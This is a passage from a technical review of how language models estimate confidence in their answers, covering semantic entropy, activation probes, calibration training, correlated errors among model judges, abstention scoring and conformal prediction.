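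Agreement also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of five wrong answers that share the same meaning and so have zero entropy. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Averaging the agreement score with stated confidence did not reliably improve the results. Three samples allow only four possible scores, which limits how finely they can rank answers, so the test may understate how well ten or twenty samples could work.

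### Classifiers trained on internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These sometimes differ between right and wrong answers, so researchers can train a classifier to predict from them whether an answer is correct. For training data, they collect many answers, grade them and record the activations for each. The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability that the answer is correct.

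A probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer, but it requires graded training answers and access to the model's internals. Kang and colleagues add that trained methods tend to depend on the subject matter they learned from. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of this in a linear probe on the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 on questions like those it had learned from and 0.38 on other benchmarks. Its AUROC was close to chance on both, so even on familiar questions it had mainly learned the model's average accuracy.

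Probes did better in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025). They read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Given two trivia questions, each with one right answer, linear probes correctly identified the one that left the model more uncertain 65 to 75% of the time, and small neural networks did so 69 to 80% of the time. Semantic entropy still did better for most of the six models, at 73 to 91%.

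### Training a model to report its confidence

In the usual training for reasoning, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and changes the reward to

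reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, so for any given answer, the best q is the true probability p that it is right.

The formula gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and report 0% confidence, even though that would be perfectly calibrated. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so the most probable answer always has the highest expected reward. A deliberate error earns 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average. The logarithmic score would not work here, because the same honest answer would earn an average of 0.3 − 0.61, or about −0.31, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

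The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. They compared several confidence scores on HotpotQA and on six benchmarks not used in training.

| Source of the score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other benchmarks | ECE, other benchmarks |
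|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier of the same size | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

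RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). The ordinary model's figures are what one would expect if it reported close to 100% confidence in every answer. Token probabilities were best at ranking correct HotpotQA answers above incorrect ones, but they were almost as overconfident, because the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning and then gives the tokens that restate it probabilities near 100%. Fitting a temperature might correct much of that error with little computation.

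On unfamiliar benchmarks, Damani and colleagues' trained model did best on both measures, though its error of 0.21 is still large. The classifier came closest to it on calibration, but requires training and running a second model as large as the first. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Both methods need questions whose answers can be graded by a program, called a verifier, and any mistakes in its grading lead to mistakes in the model's confidence.

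### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model may be unsure because it lacks a fact (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has more than one acceptable answer (aleatoric uncertainty). More knowledge would reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A model that lacks a fact should search for it or decline to answer, but neither is needed when a question has several good answers.

Tomov and colleagues write the division as a formula. Let p* be the true distribution over acceptable answers and p the model's distribution. Then

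total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*), the entropy of the acceptable answers, is the aleatoric part. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It is the average of log(p*/p) over those answers, and it is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one.

Suppose someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, and a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each. If all three are equally acceptable, the divergence between the true answer distribution and the model's is zero, so the model's spread of answers reflects no missing knowledge. If the model splits its probability equally among three answers to a different question, and only one of them is right, the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.10. Semantic entropy is 1.10 in both cases because it depends only on the model's own distribution, which has the same shape. Tomov and colleagues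 prove more generally that no score computed only from the model's answer distribution can distinguish two such cases.

If every question has exactly one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the problem disappears. Most benchmarks are like this, which helps explain why entropy does well on them. On questions with several right answers, the share of pairs that semantic entropy ranked correctly fell from 73–91% to 52–59% (chance is 50%). The share fell from 85–87% to about 50% for disagreement among three different models, and to 57–65% for linear probes. The models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers estimated the true distributions from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia. Their test is also stricter than most users need, because a model that always gave the same correct answer, such as "oxygen", to a question with several would count as highly uncertain.

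In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 confidence scores identify wrong answers from four open models and GPT-4.1. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Their measure is 1 if discarding the least confident answers first removes every wrong answer before any right one, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Semantic entropy achieved 0.59 on single-answer questions, 0.43 on those with several answers, and 0.44 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. The models' stated confidence achieved 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42, but results varied widely by model. On single-answer questions, it achieved 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B.

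Questions with several correct answers raise a model's uncertainty score and vague questions lower it, so a single threshold can't correct both errors. If N answers are equally good and the model divides its probability equally among them, each gets 1/N, and a correct answer's uncertainty rises by log N. But if a vague question such as "When did the calendar change?" is put to a model, it may answer 1752 every time with high probability, as if the user had specified Britain. The models in the study almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty was lower on vague questions than on questions they answered incorrectly.

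Vagueness in a question doesn't fit well under either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, because a user can remove it by rephrasing. Goloburda and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate source of uncertainty, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude for language models. Specialists also apply the labels differently. *Semantic Energy* describes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty only, while Tomov and colleagues show that it tracks epistemic uncertainty when each question has one right answer.

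Separating the sources of uncertainty requires more than the answers to one prompt. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that compares answers to several clarified versions of a question. "When did the calendar change?" might become one question about Britain and another about Russia. If the model consistently answers 1752 to the first and 1918 to the second, the uncertainty came from the ambiguous question. If its answers still vary within each version, the approach attributes the remaining uncertainty to missing knowledge. This multiplies the number of samples needed by the number of versions, and it doesn't help with the fire triangle example, where the question is already clear and three different answers are right.

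## Why a confident answer can still be wrong

Every confidence score described so far comes from the same model that produced the answer, so whatever made the answer wrong may also have made its score high. This is the main objection to treating confidence as a form of verification.

A model that has learned the wrong rule for leap years gives a high probability to a function that uses it, writes that function on every attempt, and approves it when a user asks for a review. The same mistake produces three confidence scores near 100%, which a user might misread as three independent pieces of evidence. A model that had learned no rule would probably give varying answers with low scores. Confidence scores are therefore better at detecting missing knowledge than false knowledge.

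Research on "hallucination" often mixes confident errors with expressed uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word only for confident errors and treats "I don't know" as expressed uncertainty. In its survey of authors, 95.8% agreed that studies should separate the two, but only 16.7% reported having done so.

### How often models are confident and wrong

In one test condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models from six developers stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). A provisional regrading lowers the share to about half. *HACK* (2025) studied errors on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge and found that 9 to 43% of those errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

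Agreement across samples has the same weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which students drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so high agreement was a very weak sign of correctness. GPT-4.1 is an old model and answered without reasoning first. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, since a minority of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. Some of the agreement was also on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 chose the same content on only 56% of 48 questions.

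Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's main answer. As Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. They also measured how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers, and the table gives the range of AUROCs over four open models and two sets of factual questions.

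| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Activation classifier | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Activation classifier, with a second model's activations added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy has to fail here, because a correct answer can at best tie with a self-consistent error, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

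### What models can detect about their own errors

The activation classifiers are also the best evidence against the objection. They separated correct answers from self-consistent errors far better than chance, using information that the sampled answers didn't contain, so a network's activations can evidently contain signs of an error that don't appear in its output.

Such signs can appear before the model writes anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe on a small Qwen model's activations at the end of each of 444 programming task descriptions. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88, or 0.84 after adjusting for the length of the description.

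A probe could predict whether an answer is right merely by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this and found that, early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty. They still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

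Models can also reject wrong answers when the mistake is obvious to them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not written, and the model replaced 99% of the unrelated ones, 93% of the easy ones and 75% of the plausible ones. On this account, a model approves its own errors mainly because they look plausible to it. Plausibility doesn't explain everything, though. *Verification Mirage* adjusted for how convincing each model's errors were and still found that verifiers favoured their own errors.

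A model's probability estimates can be useful even when they are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10%, because it repeatedly treated a plausible simplification of the problem as a full proof. Still, the conjectures it settled tended to get higher estimates (AUROC 0.71). It settled three of the eight it rated at 80 to 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated at 50 to 59%. A mathematician could use these scores to decide which conjecture to try first, but not to decide whether a proof is right.

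### What calibration training teaches

If the information is there, training might teach a model to report it. Yax and colleagues examined what ten small open models learn from such training. Each model had to predict its accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering, where accuracy means the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers compared these predictions with the accuracy itself and with the model's consistency:

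consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

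Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training, though the trained predictions came from a probe rather than from stated percentages. On medical questions, however, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Where the model reliably chose a wrong option, it often predicted that it would do well. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency.

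The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test questions came from different specialties from the training ones. To see whether this mattered, the researchers tested every trained model on every dataset. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on arithmetic, but on science and medicine their predictions tracked how consistent their answers were. The predictions of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every dataset. Among individual questions, too, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely the predictions matched consistency.

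Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from a model's past results. This weakens the reply to the objection, because the models learned where they were confidently wrong from an external answer key, through graded answers to similar questions. On unfamiliar topics, they relied instead on a signal that is the same whether a model firmly knows something or firmly believes something false.

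Consistency is still useful, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. It may also transfer more easily to new subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained models on factual questions and tested them on school mathematics. The calibration error was 0.03 with a training target based on entropy and 0.33 with the Brier score. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.67, so the entropy-trained model had a better overall level of confidence but was no better at identifying wrong answers.

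It is unclear how far these findings extend. Yax and colleagues tested small models that were compressed to save memory and answered without reasoning. When Tan and colleagues trained their classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the classifiers kept an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors. This suggests that some signs of confident error carry over, at least between trivia and school science.

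### What a second check adds

The value of any further check, including a confidence threshold, depends on which errors it makes. Of the 1,000 answers in the opening example, 80% are correct. The verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.6 accepts 760 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. Suppose we add a second check that has the same two rates when tested on all 1,000 answers.

| Checks passed | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Share correct |
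|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 760 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Both, with independent errors | 722 | 32 | 0.96 |
| Both, if the second accepts three quarters of the remaining wrong answers | 722 | 60 | 0.92 |
| Both, with identical errors | 760 | 80 | 0.90 |

Independence here means that, among correct answers and among wrong answers separately, passing the first check doesn't change the chance of passing the second. The second check then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4, just as the first did. In general, it multiplies them by

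P(second accepts | correct, first accepted) / P(second accepts | wrong, first accepted)

If both checks make identical errors, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. A second check can even slightly lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. If it accepts the same 80 wrong answers but rejects a different 5% of the correct ones, 720 correct answers remain and that share falls from 0.905 to 0.900.

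A developer who wants to add a confidence threshold after a verifier should test it on the answers the verifier accepted. Wrong answers that get past a verifier tend to be plausible, and the answering model is probably confident in many of them too.

### A second model's surprise

A model with different training may not share the misconception. In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to use this. The answering model writes an answer, and a second model reads the question and answer once, without writing anything. As it reads, it computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer. Its surprise is the perplexity

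perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_v(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and p_v is the second model's probability. For an answer of one token, this is simply 1 divided by the probability. Suppose the question is when Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar. If the second model gives "1752" a probability of 0.8 and "1700" a probability of 0.02, their perplexities are 1.25 and 50. The answering model's confidence in 1700 doesn't enter the calculation.

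The researchers tested pairs of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the second model's perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own entropy over its answer tokens. When the answering model was wrong and the second model would have been right, the second model's perplexity averaged nine times its level in the other cases, while the answering model's entropy hardly changed.

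The second model's perplexity was less reliable than the answering model's own entropy when the task was retrieving facts. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its mean AUROC was 0.656 when the models could read a source text, against 0.732 for the answering model's entropy. Without the text, the scores were 0.750 and 0.779. The second model often lacked the same facts as the first. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers with the source text, Qwen's perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Perplexity also penalises correct answers that use unexpected words. The second model's entropy is less affected by this because it measures how unsure the model was at each token instead of how unlikely it found the token. With the source text, it scored 0.743, slightly better than the answering model's own entropy.

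The next table compares these scores with methods that generate more text. It covers pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher than the first's. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 | Almost none |
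| Second model's perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 | One reading |
| Second model's entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 | One reading |
| P(True) from the second model | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 | One reading |
| Whether the second model's own answer matches | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 | One more answer |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 | Ten more answers, plus comparisons |

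Gorbett and Jana estimate that generating an answer of T tokens takes up to T times as much compute as having a second model read one, and that generating ten takes up to 10T times as much. On MMLU, however, an answer is a single letter, so having the second model answer the question takes about as much compute as having it read the answer, and works slightly better. Reading saves a lot of compute on GSM8K, where solutions can be as long as 256 tokens, but there perplexity is much less accurate than comparing answers. Every second model was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so a user with enough compute for a full second answer could often just use that answer. Perplexity makes most sense as a low-compute way to choose which answers to check more thoroughly.

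### How far models share their errors

All of this relies on models making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the study adjusted for developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend when it compared only models from different developers.

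Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models choose the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models and compares each pair of models with that estimate. The correction matters for explaining why models err together, but it matters less to someone using one model to check another, since a tempting option that misleads both gets past the check either way.

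Estimates of how often different models make the same error vary widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap, with Llama-3.1-70B consistently making the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their criterion is much stricter, since every sample from both models must agree, and their questions were open-ended, with many more possible wrong answers. Adding a second model's activations improved their classifiers because the overlap was low.

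### What shared errors mean for panels of judges

A panel of model judges provides less evidence than its number of votes suggests. If k judges have similar error rates and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so more judges of the same kind soon add almost nothing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones and limits any number of such judges to the equivalent of about 2.6. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.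 The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The correct labels came from a majority of 100 people, who disagreed on many items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Newer and better AI judges still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40).

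Wrong reference labels could account for some of this correlation, because accurate judges all appear wrong on a mislabelled pair. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made true errors on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation between their errors would still be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues showed that label noise barely changes their estimate for weaker judges, but those judges err so often that a few bad labels make little difference.

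Adding weaker judges with different errors sometimes helps. When the researchers added five small open models to the six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was best, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three. A developer needs a sample of cases that people have labelled reliably to tell which panel will work better.

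Shared errors also distort comparisons between AI systems. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of responses, a statistical test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent overstates the evidence. In repeated samples from one set of pairs, such a test found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

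## Setting thresholds and obtaining error guarantees

A confidence score can reduce the number of errors that reach users even if some wrong answers receive high scores. In selective answering, a system gives only the answers whose confidence passes a threshold and withholds the others or refers them to a stronger check. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

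### The trade-off between coverage and errors

Suppose a model answers five questions and a developer sorts the answers by confidence. Each row of the table shows what happens if the developer sets the threshold so that the answer in that row is the lowest-confidence answer the model still gives.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | Right | 40% | 0% |
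| 80% | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 55% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. To summarise it in one number, researchers average the risk over all N possible cut-offs, which gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC):

AURC = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident answers. In the example the AURC is about 0.20, and lower is better. It would be 0.13 if the two wrong answers were ranked last, and a random order would give 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. Even a perfect ranking can't bring the AURC to zero when some answers are wrong, so it reflects accuracy as well as ranking. Errors among the most confident answers count most. An error in first place raises all five risks in the average and adds about eleven times as much to the total as an error in last place, which raises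 only one.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* turned these weights into a training reward. Its method pools 1,536 sampled answers, ranks them by the model's stated confidence, and rewards each right answer and penalises each wrong one by its weight in the AURC. The table compares this method with other training methods for Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA. RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, adds the Brier score to the reward.

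| Training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | AURC on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| AURC reward | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

RLCR produced the best-calibrated model but not the best one for deciding which questions to answer. On questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, the RLCR model averaged 45% confidence in its right answers and 39% in its wrong ones, while the AURC-trained model averaged 89% and 52%.

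A threshold high enough to meet an accuracy target can leave very few questions answered. The researchers applied the HotPotQA models to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which each model was right 57 to 59% of the time, and set a target of 75% accuracy. They chose thresholds on 1,272 questions and tested them on 1,273 others. The model trained only on correctness never reached the target, because even its answers with 100% confidence were right only 67% of the time. The AURC-trained model reached 78.9% accuracy on the test questions but answered only 3% of them (about 38). RLCR's accuracy was 81.0% on the questions used to choose its threshold but 72.2% on the test questions, of which it answered 1.4% (about 18). These test samples are too small to show that only the AURC-trained model met the target.

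### When abstaining beats guessing

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only if the confidence p is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

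In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks adopt this rule and state t in the instructions for each question. (Their text gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) At the time, most benchmarks gave zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right was better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They argued that adding a few tests for made-up answers would not help much while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made the case against accuracy-based grading again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

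Stating the threshold in the instructions matters because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to have the right level of caution for it. If models are told the threshold, one model can do best at every value by changing how often it answers. Testers can then check whether a model withholds more answers as the threshold rises and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough.

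It is unclear how many benchmarks have adopted such scoring. AA-Omniscience, a factual test on which Anthropic reports results, deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set that test's accuracy record in April 2026 with 57%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining nearly nine times out of ten. Subtracting its wrong answers would therefore leave a score of about 0.2 points per question. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining, still ranks models by accuracy.

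### Training a model to abstain, or a filter to do it

A developer can train the answering model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and train a separate filter that decides which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. It used the same incentive on a different scale, with a right answer earning 1 − t points and a wrong one losing t. Stating the threshold in the prompt did little good without training. The untrained model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong.

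For the filter, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and used 500 more questions to rescale its scores. They compared the filter with the original model's P(True) score, rescaled using the same 500 questions. The table shows the results at two thresholds on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. At threshold t, answering beats always abstaining only if the error rate is below 1 − t.

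| Questions | Error rate must be below | P(True): answered | P(True): wrong | Trained filter: answered | Trained filter: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, t = 0.65 | 35% | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, t = 0.85 | 15% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, t = 0.65 | 35% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, t = 0.85 | 15% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

Across the two thresholds combined, the trained filter raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among given answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open it made fewer errors than P(True) but still did worse than a system that never answers. This was partly because answers had to match the answer key's wording, and a review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting those grades left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged and brought the NQ-Open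 score close to zero, but not clearly above it.

Training the answering model itself gave no consistent gain across four variants, each run three times. One variant learned from rewards that depended on the stated threshold t, yet raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced its coverage by only 2 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the training signal, which compares each response with other responses to the same question. If none of the responses abstains, a higher t lowers every reward by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. A model that rarely abstains therefore gets little feedback about when it should.

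### Conformal prediction step by step

The thresholds described so far are based on past performance and don't guarantee an error rate on later questions. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate, if new cases resemble the examples. In its basic form, it returns a set of possible answers instead of one.

Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and accepts a 10% chance that the set will miss the right one. For each question, the developer computes a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The developer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

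⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where m is the number of examples, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 100 × 0.9 is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the system computes the score that each option would have if it were right, and keeps every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. A model asked when Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar might assign 55% to 1752, 30% to 1700, 10% to 1582 and 5% to 1918. The system would keep 1752 and 1700 in the set.

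The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question is the same kind of case as the 99 others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, or slightly more if some scores are tied. This holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or make no sense, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

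The method is useless with too few examples. With eight examples and a 10% target, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the system has to keep every option. A 1% target needs at least 99 examples.

### What the guarantee covers

The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 examples and the new case is equally likely. Under this condition,

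P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage". It is an average over random draws of both the examples and the new case, and it differs from the share of questions answered.

The guarantee holds on average over all questions, not within each group of them. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, the sets for the hard 20% can contain it only 60% of the time and the average is still 90%. The guarantee also averages over the possible draws of examples used to set the threshold, so the long-run rate for one particular draw can differ from the target. With 99 examples, that rate can range from about 83% to about 95%. A thousand examples would usually keep it within about 2 percentage points of the target.

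The guarantee also does not apply to answers that a system selects afterwards. Suppose a developer shows users an answer only when the set has a single option. Over 1,000 questions, about 100 sets will miss the right answer. If 400 sets have one option and all the sets that miss are among them, a quarter of the answers shown will be wrong. This is realistic because models can be confident in wrong answers. A model that gives the wrong answer 1700 a probability of 97% produces a set containing only that answer.

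A variant called conformal abstention limits the chance that a system releases a wrong answer to a randomly chosen question. Terven and colleagues point out that this chance differs from the error rate among released answers. For example, a system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong meets a 5% limit, although half of its answers are wrong.

### Removing claims from a long answer

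A long answer can't be picked from a short list of options, so conformal factuality removes claims until the rest are probably all true. A program splits the answer into claims and scores each one, for example by how strongly a source text supports it. For each labelled example, the developer finds the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true. With 99 examples and a 10% target error rate, the final cut-off is the 90th smallest of these values. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the final cut-off. If the new answer is exchangeable with the examples, there is at least a 90% chance that every remaining claim is true.

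Suppose the four claims in the earlier calendar paragraph have these scores: 0.95 for Gregory XIII introducing the calendar, 0.90 for the ten missing days, 0.70 for Britain adopting it in 1700, and 0.55 for Lilius's proposal. The claim about Britain is false, so the lowest safe cut-off for this answer is 0.70, which also removes the true claim about Lilius. If the final cut-off, calculated from all the examples, is 0.92, the true claim about the ten days is also removed. A cut-off of 0.97 removes every claim, and the empty answer counts as fully factual because it contains no false claim.

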